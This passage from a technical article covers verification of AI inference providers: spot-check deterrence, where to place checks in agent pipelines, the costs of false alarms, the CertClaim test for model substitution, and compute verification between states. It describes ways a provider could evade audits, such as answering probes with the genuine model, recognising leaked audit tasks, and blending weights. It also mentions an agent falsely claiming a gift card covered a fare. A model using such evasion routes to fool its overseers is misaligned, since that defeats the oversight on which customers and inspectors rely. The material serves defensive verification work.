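Taking the whole deposit at once would close this gap, but one false positive would then ruin an honest provider. Shang and colleagues propose checking more often after suspicious signals, such as unusual response times, and increasing penalties for providers with a suspicious record. In their model, responding to such signals lets a service set its baseline checking rate 2.6 times lower. The benefit disappears if a substitute model can imitate the claimed one on every signal.

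Customers of ordinary commercial providers hold no deposit, but they can end the contract. If a customer checks 1% of calls with a perfect check, a provider can deviate on about 100 calls on average before it is caught. If it saves half a cent on each, it risks the contract to save 50 cents. Even if the check catches only 1.3% of the deviating calls it examines, *IMMACULATE*'s lowest measured rate for 8-bit answers, the provider saves less than $40 on average before the first detection. These estimates apply only if the customer can trust an alarm enough to act on it.

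Checking a small share of calls is a much weaker deterrent when one call is worth a lot. If someone would pay $100,000 to change a single loan decision, a perfect check on 1% of calls deters the provider only if the penalty is above $10 million.

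## Placing checks under limits of cost and delay

Checking a step's output can cost far more than producing it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) compared common ways of using models to check another model's output. A single check on one output raised the delay by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times. These multiples are probably so high partly because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the outputs, while one of the checks used a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Even so, a developer with a limited budget has to decide which steps to check, how strong each check should be, and whether the system waits for the result.

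### Finding the steps where errors do most damage

Ro and colleagues' system, also called Sherlock, ranks steps by introducing faults on purpose:

1. Run the workflow on a task with a known answer, at temperature zero.
2. Choose one step and damage it by changing its instructions, removing the context it received from earlier steps, or replacing its output with a faulty one. About half the faults are of the last kind, in line with an earlier study of how real multi-agent systems fail.
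3. Rerun the later steps and measure how much the accuracy of the final answer falls.
4. Average the fall over many faults.

Ro and colleagues did this for more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the second most damaging, since a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most sensitive. The number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference.

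Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then the others in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks. In the pipeline from the Snowball experiment, a budget of two checks would cover the finished report and the researcher's figures.

The ranking measures how much damage a fault does, not how often a step fails. A last step that only formats the answer would rank first even if it almost never went wrong, so a developer should also estimate each step's error rate. The benchmarks also score only the final answer, so a step that sends a payment halfway through a task could rank low even though an error there might be the most expensive in the system.

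### Choosing between cheap and thorough checks

To choose a check for a given step, Sherlock scores each candidate by its gain in accuracy $P$ minus its weighted cost $C$:

$$U = P-\lambda C.$$

The developer sets $\lambda$, the minimum accuracy gain required for each unit of cost. A check's score is its accuracy gain minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Suppose a cheap check adds 10 percentage points of accuracy for 1 cent, and a thorough one adds 12 points for 5 cents. If $\lambda$ is 1 point for each cent, the cheap check scores 9 and the thorough one scores 7. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 points for each cent, the cheap check scores 9.75 and the thorough one scores 10.75. A small trained model predicts from the text of each task which check will score highest.

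Checks that use more computation sometimes make the output worse. One method collects several answers and looks for the majority view. On a tool-use benchmark, the unchecked model was right 65.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when a judge model selected one of the existing answers, but fell to 39.7% when the same judge wrote a new answer from them, which takes more computation. Ro and colleagues attribute such losses to the judge's specialised training, which made it more likely to ignore formatting instructions.

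Fixed rules take so little time and money that a developer can usually run them on every step where they apply. The deterministic checks in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of handoffs between agents, take microseconds. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, reports that rule-based checks cost a fraction of a cent per citation and a single model call costs a few cents. Checkers that let a model look things up cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a proportional gain in accuracy. *HALLMARK* concludes that model-based checks are worth the expense mainly where errors are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

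### When a stronger check pays for itself

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for this choice from a simple model of a pipeline. In the model, a step's output can be wrong for two reasons. The step may make a new error, with probability $g$. Otherwise, it may receive a wrong input, with probability $\mu$, that the check fails to catch. If the check costs $\kappa$ and catches a wrong input with probability $\rho$, and a wrong output costs $L$, the expected cost of the step is

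$$\kappa+L\,[\,g+(1-g)(1-\rho)\mu\,].$$

Moving from a weaker check (1) to a stronger one (2) is worthwhile when the extra cost is no more than the loss it prevents:

$$\kappa_2-\kappa_1\le L\,(1-g)\,\mu\,(\rho_2-\rho_1).$$

The factor $1-g$ is there because catching a wrong input saves nothing if the step then makes an error of its own.

Suppose a wrong output costs $5 and the step makes new errors 5% of the time. If 10% of inputs are wrong, a check that raises detection from 0 to 80% is worth 5 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.80, or $0.38. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same check is worth less than one cent. The table also shows the value of a further improvement from 80 to 95%.

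| Share of inputs that are wrong | Raising detection from 0 to 80% | Raising detection from 80 to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.38 | 7.1 cents |
| 1% | 3.8 cents | 0.7 cents |
| 0.2% | 0.8 cents | 0.1 cents |

A 5-cent check would pay for itself only in the first row, and so would spending another 5 cents on the stronger version.

Anand and Singh warn against applying this rule step by step in a long chain, because each step's outputs are the next step's inputs. Checking therefore changes $\mu$ itself. The developer should instead compare the error rates that the chain settles into with and without checks:

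$$m^*=\frac{g}{g+\rho-g\rho}.$$

If each step adds 5% new errors and there are no checks, errors accumulate until every output is wrong. If checks detect 80% of errors at every step, the error rate settles at about 6.2%. When each wrong output loses $5, the checks save $4.69 per step in the long run. A developer who saw that 6.2% of inputs were wrong and applied the single-step rule would value each check at only 23 cents, and might remove the checks that keep the error rate low.

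Real pipelines are often short, so they may never reach the long-run rate. When each step makes new errors 10% of the time, Anand and Singh calculate that 41% of outputs are wrong after 5 unchecked steps and 93% after 25. If checks detect 60% of errors, about 16% of outputs are wrong after either 5 or 25 steps, so the checks prevent far more errors in the longer chain.

Their model also covers a check that deteriorates without anyone noticing, such as a software test that depends on the same faulty tool as the step it checks. In one simulated case, the best policy used the cheap test until the probability of a faulty tool reached about 35%, then switched to the most expensive check. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks with the same spending. The gain disappeared when the warning signal carried no information.

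These results come from equations and simulations, not deployed systems. The model assumes that every caught error is repaired and that a check never introduces a new one. Its most useful lesson is that a developer has to estimate the error rate before adding a check.

### The price of checking every change

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measures the costs of a check that the system has to wait for. The tests simulated airline customer service, where an agent must follow a written company policy. Before the agent books, changes or cancels a flight or issues a certificate, a second model reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation. It either allows the action or blocks it and explains what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. It does not check actions that only read data.

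Each agent attempted the 50 tasks four times, with a checking model of the same type as the agent. A task counts as reliable in the table if the agent succeeded all four times. The correct response to 24 of the tasks was to refuse.

| Agent | Reliable on all tasks | Reliable on refusals | Added delay per task | Added cost per trial of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 13.0 s | $0.56 |
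| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 19.1 s | $0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 44.8 s | $0.35 |

The added cost is only 0.7 to 1.6 cents per task. For GPT 5.4, the single-attempt success rate rose from 64% to 71%, so each additional success cost about 16 cents. The delay is the greater burden, since the average Gemini task took 112 seconds instead of 67.5. The added time includes both the check and the extra conversation after a block.

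The improvement came mainly from refusals. On the 26 tasks that required an action, reliability was unchanged for two agents and rose slightly for Sonnet. The check helped little in two other domains tested with GPT 5.4, where it made one more task reliable out of 114 in retail and one more in telecoms. A company should therefore test such a check on its own tasks before accepting the delay.

A smaller checking model, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the median delay of passed checks from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds. Average task time was only 0.4 seconds longer than without any check. Reliability fell from 58% to 52%, still above the 46% measured without checks, and two of the 24 refusal tasks were no longer reliable. That trade-off is reasonable for a live conversation, but the slower model would probably be worth the extra delay for large payments.

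The information given to a check matters as much as the model that runs it. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, the agent failed every attempt at a task that required an action, because the checking model could no longer determine whether the customer had agreed. A rival method that checks only the details of the proposed action reduced Sonnet's reliability from 72% to 58% because it blocked too many legitimate changes. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own action with the same policy and checklist, its reliability was 50%, compared with 58% with a separate check.

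PolicyGuard's errors show where a fixed rule would do better. It accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a $192 fare difference, and only the booking system's refusal prevented the purchase. A rule that reads the card's balance would have caught the error. In another case, it blocked a customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply was not simply "yes".

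### Waiting, running alongside and checking later

A blocking check stops the next step until the check returns a result. A parallel check runs while the following steps continue, and a later check examines a call or action after it has taken effect.

| Timing | Added delay | When the check finds an error | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The whole running time of the check | The next step has not started | Payments, deletions, messages to customers |
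| Parallel | Only the time by which the check outlasts the steps running alongside it | The system discards and repeats those steps | Calculations, drafts, searches |
| Later | None | The effects remain until someone repairs them | Changes in the served model, failed deliveries |

When a step finishes, Sherlock starts the check on its output and the next steps at the same time. If the check leaves the output essentially unchanged, the system keeps the later work. Otherwise, it returns to the checked step, inserts the corrected output and reruns the steps that depended on it.

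The running time of a check limits how many later steps the system can complete while it waits for the result. Suppose a check takes six seconds and the next three steps take two, three and four seconds. The first two steps finish in five seconds, before the check does, but the third doesn't. If those two steps and their own checks cost 4 cents, and the first check revises 30% of outputs enough to force a restart, the expected waste is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 cents.

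To decide whether a revision matters, the system measures how much wording the old and new outputs share. This takes under 0.05 seconds, compared with two to three seconds for asking a model. It works fairly well for ordinary text but fails for mathematics and code, where one changed character can make an answer wrong. The system therefore always repeats the later steps after a revision to mathematics or code.

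Running checks in parallel, instead of waiting for each one, reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 21.9% on instruction-following tasks, 30.6% on mathematics and 48.7% on programming. The reduction was only about 5% for the slowest mathematics tasks. Sherlock as a whole improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over unchecked workflows, and its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Ro and colleagues tested it with small models on benchmark tasks, so the savings may differ in a commercial service.

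Discarding later steps fixes a mistake only if those steps had no effect outside the system. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to place checks. A small model works through a task and runs searches and lookups immediately, because the system can delete a wrong lookup from the record. It stops before the first action that would change something, such as placing an order. A large model then reads the latest group of steps, accepts those before the first mistake and corrects the mistaken step.

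On the airline tasks, this arrangement succeeded 86.0% of the time, the same as the large model alone, and took 126 seconds per task instead of 305. On retail tasks, it scored 87.7%, compared with the large model's 88.6%, in about half the time. On long business workflows, however, it closed only 44% of the gap between the small model and the large one. The method also needs more total computation, although the large model generates much less text.

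Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPECMEM* why high confidence in a predicted action doesn't justify running it early. Their system predicts an agent's next action from the user's past ones. If a customer paid a supplier $100 last month and now wants to pay $120, repeating the old payment looks almost right but would send the wrong amount. Song and colleagues therefore label each tool in advance as safe or unsafe to run early, depending on whether a premature call could have an outside effect that nobody can undo. Deleting the wrong file, for example, is a loss even if repeating the call would do no further harm.

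Developers can make more actions reversible by running them in a temporary copy of the environment. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that does this and accepts the result only if the agent then requests exactly the same action and the original environment has not changed. This suits edits to files or a test database. Developers cannot run a real bank transfer in a copy, so the check has to finish before the money leaves. The system in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) also holds unsafe calls, and the model can change or cancel them while they wait.

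Some failures become visible only after an action. If a payment request times out, the bank may or may not have sent the money, and an immediate retry could pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a check that reads the resulting state and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because a ledger may take time to update. The check only reads, so the system can safely repeat it until it returns true or false.

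Drift in the served model, such as a change to cheaper weights, suits a later check because its cost usually builds up gradually. Suppose a service handles 20,000 tasks a day and drift raises the share of wrong results from 2.0 to 2.5%. If each wrong result costs 20 cents to repair, the drift costs $20 a day, or $60 if it is found after three days. Delaying individual calls to check for drift would help little, since black-box tests need evidence from many calls. Payments are better checked beforehand because a single wrong transfer can cause the whole loss.

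Late corrections can cause new errors when many agents keep adjusting to one another. Suppose several agents have already lowered an estimate that was too high, and a delayed correction then makes them lower it again. The estimate is now too low, and the next late correction may push it too far the other way. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives limits on how strong a delayed correction can be before such swings grow. Its tests on factual questions were inconclusive, so the limits justify caution in designing such systems but are not an established rule.

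### A worked design for 100,000 calls a day

All the numbers in this example are invented, except where it refers to the sample sizes for spot checks. A company processes 20,000 supplier invoices a day with an open-weight model that it rents from a provider. Each invoice needs five calls at 0.5 cents each, so the 100,000 calls cost $500 a day. The company makes these assumptions:

- 2,000 invoices a day lead to a payment. A wrong payment costs $50 on average for the 1,900 ordinary ones and $1,000 for the 100 large ones.
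- Fixed rules compare the payee, amount and bank details with the company's records. After these rules, 1% of proposed payments are still wrong.
- A standard model check costs 2 cents, takes 3 seconds and detects 70% of wrong payments. A stronger one costs 17 cents, takes 20 seconds and detects 90%.
- Each model check also blocks 2% of correct payments. A person reviews every blocked payment at a cost of $2, after an average wait of 30 minutes.

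The company first applies the allocation rule to payments. It ignores $g$ because the software that sends an approved payment almost never makes an error. For an ordinary payment, the standard check prevents an average loss of 50 × 0.01 × 0.70, or 35 cents, and costs about 7 cents, including the reviews it causes. The stronger check would prevent another 10 cents of losses for an extra 15 cents, so the company doesn't use it here. For a large payment, the same improvement prevents $2 of losses, which easily justifies the cost.

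Most other steps don't justify a model check. If an error there costs 10 cents and 1% of outputs are wrong, the standard check prevents less than a tenth of a cent in losses per call. Applying it to all 100,000 calls would cost $2,000 a day, four times as much as the calls themselves, and add 15 seconds to every invoice.

The system holds each payment until its check finishes. The check runs at a different provider from the main model so that one faulty service doesn't affect both. While the check runs, the system drafts the payment confirmation but doesn't send it.

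The company relies on later checks to verify the integrity of the served model. Every six hours, it sends the endpoint 250 short test requests and compares the answers with a stored reference, which should reveal a complete substitution on the same day. Each night, it rents a GPU for two hours and replays 1,000 randomly chosen calls with their seeds. If a replay flags half of deviating calls and 1% of honest ones, the spot-check calculations show that detecting a deviation takes about 160 calls if it affects 10% of traffic and about 5,500 if it affects 1%. The company would detect the larger deviation after one night and the smaller one after about six.

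| Check (invented figures) | Daily volume | Daily cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 1,000 requests | $1 | None |
| Overnight replay | 1,000 calls | $8 | None |
| Fixed rules before payment | 2,000 payments | Under 1 cent | Under 1 millisecond |
| Standard check before ordinary payments | 1,900 payments | $38 | 3 seconds |
| Stronger check before large payments | 100 payments | $17 | 20 seconds |
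| Human review of blocked payments | About 54 payments | $108 | 30 minutes |
| Total | | $172 | |

The automated checks cost $64 a day, or about 13% of what the company spends on calls, and the reviews cost more. About 40 of the 54 reviewed payments are correct, so reducing false blocks would save more money than finding a cheaper checking model. Each day, the model checks catch about 14 of the 20 wrong payments and prevent about $1,565 in losses.

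The 18,000 invoices that don't lead to a payment have no added delay. Averaged over all 20,000 invoices, the automated checks add about 0.4 seconds and the reviews add another 4.9 seconds. But the reviews delay only a few dozen customers, who each wait half an hour.

This design depends most on the assumption that 1% of proposed payments are wrong. If the true rate were below about 0.18%, the standard check would cost more than it saved on ordinary payments. Before dropping the check for that reason, the company would have to examine about 1,700 randomly chosen proposals for ordinary payments and find no errors.

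## Responding when a check fails

An alarm means that a test result passed a threshold. The probability that the provider altered the model also depends on the base rate, the share of endpoints that are altered. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 endpoints, 10 of which serve an altered model, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the test will flag 9 of the altered endpoints and about 50 of the 990 unaltered ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

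With a base rate $b$, power $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}.$$

If 10% of the endpoints were altered instead of 1%, 67% of the same test's alarms would be correct. If only 1% were altered, the verifier could get almost the same improvement by lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% without losing power.

### A measured case

*HALLMARK* found this effect in tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. It takes 2% as a realistic share of fabricated citations. The table applies the paper's measured error rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of them fabricated.

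| Checker | Fabricated citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged | True flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 20 | 158 of 980 | 1 in 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 of 20 | 688 of 980 | 1 in 39 |

Sonnet and DeepSeek find the same number of fabrications, but a person reviewing DeepSeek's flags would have four times as much work.

Letting Sonnet search databases raised its false-positive rate to about 3.4 times its earlier level. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, even though real papers are often missing from a single database. The best results came from a two-stage system in which a rule-based program settled the clear cases and a model investigated the rest. It caught 99% of fabrications with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, so about one flag in three would be correct. *HALLMARK*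 treats these results as an upper bound because its researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the benchmark rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, which *HALLMARK* attributes to drift in the hosted service. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A verifier who uses a hosted model as a check should therefore keep measuring its false-positive rate on cases known to be honest.

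### Testing every day

An honest endpoint with a 5% chance of failing each daily test has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. The verifier with 1,000 endpoints would get about 1,500 false alarms in that time, and nearly 780 of the 990 honest endpoints would have at least one.

To keep an honest endpoint's risk of any false alarm during the month at 5%, the verifier would have to lower the daily false-positive rate to about 0.17%. The verifier could instead act only after two failures in a row, which gives an honest endpoint about a 7% chance of being flagged during the month. If an endpoint is altered throughout and each daily test catches it 90% of the time, it has a 97% chance of failing twice in a row within four days. The sequential tests described earlier, which treat evidence as a series of bets, also allow daily checks without this build-up of false alarms.

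These figures assume that the daily results are independent. That assumption fails if the verifier compares every day's answers with the same stored reference. An unusual reference sample can make an honest endpoint fail day after day, and the run of failures looks like strong evidence against it.

### Sorting the causes

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the cause was intentional. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a failed check could reflect a covert violation, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or an error by the checking software in an unusual case. Mismatches in commercial services have more possible innocent causes.

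| Cause | Usual pattern | Evidence that helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or numerical noise | Disappears in a fresh test | A second test with new prompts and a new reference |
| Different inference engine (serving software) or chips | Small but persistent difference on all topics | Replay with the provider's software and hardware |
| Changed system prompt or sampling preset | Persistent difference, sometimes large | A reference run with the same settings |
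| Announced update | Begins on a known date for all customers | Release notes and samples from the developer's endpoint |
| Bug | May come and go, or affect some servers only | Replay of affected calls and the provider's server logs |
| Substitution | Persistent, or limited to some customers or requests | Replay, attestation or a proof |

Different causes can produce similar patterns of failed checks. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 repeatedly affected some users and not others, as selective substitution would. Changes in settings are especially easy to mistake for substitution, as Miao and colleagues found with their one-word fingerprints.

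### Testing against a list of permitted settings

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish permitted changes from substitution of the model. They study coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code through a program called a harness. The provider may change the system prompt, the sampling preset or the amount of reasoning without changing the model.

Six existing tests were first run on an honest service that served Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations taken from the model's documentation and common practice. Each test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. The MMD test, the rank test and IRIS rejected the service in every audit when reasoning was switched off. Most of the six were designed for endpoints where the customer sets the temperature and the prompt, so the experiment partly tested them under conditions they weren't designed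 for.

When Lu and colleagues compared their evidence with only the default configuration, collecting more of it raised the average false-positive rate from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. This happens because a permitted change really does alter the answers, and a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the difference.

Accepting a greater distance from the default does not help either. Honest services in three permitted configurations were further from it than three altered versions of the model, including an official 4-bit copy. With a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest service, the check missed all three altered versions and detected only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

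CertClaim therefore makes the permitted configurations part of the claim:

1. The verifier lists every configuration the provider may use, including the sampling preset, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical precision.
2. The verifier runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each of them.
3. To audit the service, the verifier gives it new tasks of the same kind through a harness the verifier controls. Each task has two versions that differ in one respect. In one pair, for example, only one version has a temporary failure that the agent must recover from.
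4. The verifier measures how the agent works, such as its sequence of editing and testing and the number of calls it makes. Separate short requests, called probes, test the model more directly.
5. A permutation test compares the audit with each configuration in turn.

For each configuration, the verifier has one p-value from the coding sessions and one from each kind of probe. The combined p-value is $n \times s$, capped at 1, where $n$ is the number of p-values and $s$ is the smallest. Multiplying by $n$ corrects for having several chances to find a small value. The verifier rejects the claim only if the combined p-value is at most 5% for every permitted configuration.

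Suppose a provider may run the model with reasoning on or off, and the verifier uses one kind of probe. A 4-bit copy might produce these p-values:

| Permitted configuration | Coding sessions | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

The coding sessions are consistent with the genuine model running with reasoning on, and the probe is consistent with the same model running with reasoning off. No single configuration explains both, so CertClaim rejects the claim. A method that fitted a separate configuration to each kind of evidence would have accepted it.

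Lu and colleagues prove that an honest provider fails an audit of any size at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the provider uses one listed configuration throughout and that the verifier's runs of the genuine model are representative of it.

### How well the method works

The experiments covered eight claimed models in 18 combinations of model, harness and tasks. CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six earlier methods reached 0.77. With the threshold set so that 1% of honest audits failed, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes on average. At those rates, the verifier with 1,000 endpoints would still get about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones.

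Lu and colleagues call the method valid in all 18 combinations, but their criterion is lenient. They count a method as valid unless the data clearly show a false-positive rate above 5%, so one combination passed with a measured rate of 7.1%.

Detection was weakest for blends, which mix the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model, with an average AUC of 0.877. Some blends of the coding model Devstral with its predecessor changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted settings did, and sending more probes barely improved detection.

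A provider can also try to recognise the test. When the simulated provider answered half of one type of probe with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15%. When audits used invented coding tasks, a simple classifier that had seen ten leaked audits recognised at least 99.6% of later ones. It recognised at most 1.1% when the tasks came from the same real software projects as ordinary customers' requests, so verifiers should use tasks of that kind.

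The larger practical difficulty is the list of permitted settings. The guarantee does not cover an honest provider that adopts a new system prompt until the verifier adds that prompt to the list and runs the genuine model with it. It also does not cover a provider that switches between two permitted settings during an audit, perhaps to compare them on live customers. The experiments varied sampling, reasoning, system prompts, project context and 8-bit precision, but did not include a change of inference engine as a permitted variation.

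### Who decides how much variation is acceptable

No statistical test can determine which differences a customer should accept. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, for example, a threshold that accepted honest runs with Hugging Face's software would tend to accept runs with an 8-bit cache as well. Lu and colleagues had to make their own judgment, counting official 8-bit versions as permitted and an official 4-bit version as a substitute, although the same developer had published both kinds for Qwen3.5-27B.

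Providers have an incentive to list many permitted configurations, because each one gives a substitute another chance to pass. In one of Lu and colleagues' probes, at a temperature of 0.5, the 4-bit copy looked almost like the genuine model with reasoning off, but the difference was obvious at a temperature of 1. A customer should therefore ask for a short list, or for a record of the configuration used on each call, so that the verifier has to compare the call with only one configuration.

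The customer and provider should agree in the contract, before anyone has seen a test result, on the permitted engines and precisions, the notice required for updates, and the test that will settle a complaint. The customer knows which errors matter for its work, and the provider knows which settings it needs to change. Scientific conferences lack this kind of agreement for citation checkers. According to *HALLMARK*, they have no common definition of a hallucinated citation, and the ranking of the tools changes if a real paper cited with wrong details doesn't count as one.

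### The order of escalation

The first responses to an alarm should be cheap and need no accusation. Later ones take more work but give evidence about the cause.

1. **Repeat the test on fresh prompts.** The verifier should collect a new reference sample too, read some raw answers for formatting faults, and check whether its own software has changed. Of the 9 altered and 50 honest endpoints flagged in the opening example, about 8 altered and 2 or 3 honest ones would fail again, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes that the false alarms were due to chance. An honest endpoint with a different inference engine may fail every time.
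2. **Compare with a second trusted source.** This could be the developer's own endpoint or a copy the verifier runs. If the second source also fails, the fault is probably in the reference or the test. If both sources changed on the same day, an update is the likely explanation.
3. **Replay the logged calls.** Replay tests the calls that customers relied on, so a provider can't escape it by correcting its service after the alarm. With a proprietary model, the provider's staff have to do it.
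4. **Ask the provider for stronger evidence.** The customer should send the identifiers and times of the affected calls, and ask for the settings, software version and hardware used. If the provider supports them, the customer can also ask for an attestation report or a proof. It should keep its test prompts private so that it can use them again.
5. **Reroute or suspend.** If the provider can't explain the difference, the customer can move the affected work elsewhere or stop it until someone finds the cause.

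A customer can sometimes protect itself before the fifth step. Suppose an altered endpoint would cause $500 a day in losses. After the first alarm, the chance that the endpoint is altered is about 15%, so the expected loss is $77 a day. If rerouting costs $40 a day, the customer should reroute at once and investigate afterwards. If rerouting costs $200 a day, it should wait for the second test. If that test also fails, the expected loss rises to about $383 a day, and rerouting is worthwhile. Temporary rerouting requires much less certainty than publicly accusing the provider or ending the contract. The customer should test the replacement provider in advance, because it may have faults too.

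The answer to the fourth step can also mean different things. In Cankaya's proposed system, the operator commits to its records in advance and fails the challenge outright if it can't produce a record that matches the commitment. If the record matches but replay gives a different result, the cause could be false information about the settings, a technical problem or a different computation from the one claimed, so the mismatch leads to an investigation. A commercial provider that never promised to keep such records has not failed outright in this way if it has none to show.

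### Records to keep in advance

Most of these steps are impossible if nobody kept the necessary information at the time of the call.

| Record | Who can keep it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request and answer, with time, account and call identifier | Customer | Finding and replaying affected calls |
| Requested model, sampling settings and seed | Customer and provider | Checking how the provider chose each token |
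| Signed receipt, if available | Customer | Proving what the provider returned |
| Dated reference answers, test prompts and thresholds | Verifier | Repeating the test and showing that nobody changed the rules |
| Scores from honest runs | Verifier | Estimating the false-positive rate |
| Exact weights, software versions and type of chip | Provider | Reproducing the numbers |
| Division of work between chips, and batch size at each step | Provider | Reproducing the order of additions |
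| Dates of updates, changed prompts and known faults | Provider | Explaining a change without a replay |

The provider's technical records can be small, because only the batch size changes from step to step. The full text of requests and answers takes more space and may contain private data. The provider can keep this text and give the verifier only hashes of it, but must then store the text for as long as the verifier may ask about it.

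Researchers neglect such records too. Of the 42 result files released with *HALLMARK*, only three identify the exact data tested and the time of the run, and none gives the version of the tool. Most of the model names are aliases that a provider can later point to a different model version. Anyone who gets different results today would struggle to find out why.

### Coarse and fine evidence between states

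False alarms are also central to a dispute about how rival states could verify each other's use of AI hardware. Coarse evidence consists of totals, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the share of hardware used for training. Cankaya expects that such totals won't be enough to guard against secret development or deployment. A verifier can learn little from them about whether a country runs only approved models, or whether it uses an approved model for a banned purpose.

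His draft therefore requires evidence of every computation. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Inspectors would later choose random samples, and the operator would feed the matching data into a sealed environment that replays the computations. Coarse measurements have a supporting role, such as comparing the amount of text produced with what the hardware could have produced.

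Cankaya argues that sampling keeps the computation for zero-knowledge proofs manageable. He calculates that, for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The calculation uses proving times for a 13-billion-parameter model, and he estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computation per proof.

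Commenters on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubted that such fine-grained evidence would work in practice. One objected that exact replay would force operators to rebuild much of their software and drive work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that ordinary software already gives identical results for model calls under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training.

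Another objection is that the AI programs searching the sampled records for banned uses would raise many false alarms, which a cheating state could use to persuade inspectors to ignore real ones. The commenter who raised it contrasted these programs with a firm limit on computation or a list of approved models. Under the draft, inspectors would screen millions of computations a day, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 100 false alarms per million.

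Cankaya argues that checks can deter a state that wants to cheat in secret because it can't risk being caught even once. Deterrence works only if the other side can tell cheating from error. Cankaya acknowledges this problem in his draft and calls for tests that identify the usual false positives, followed by an agreed procedure of increasing disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify what that procedure would involve.

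The objection is strong for judgements about how someone used a model, but weaker for checks with a definite answer. Cankaya considers whether a model is on an approved list to be an unambiguous check. Fine-grained evidence also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. One commenter argued that the plan needs at least a trusted way to track chips, since a state could otherwise build a data centre in secret. Cankaya agreed, but treats chip tracking as a separate problem that has to be solved first.
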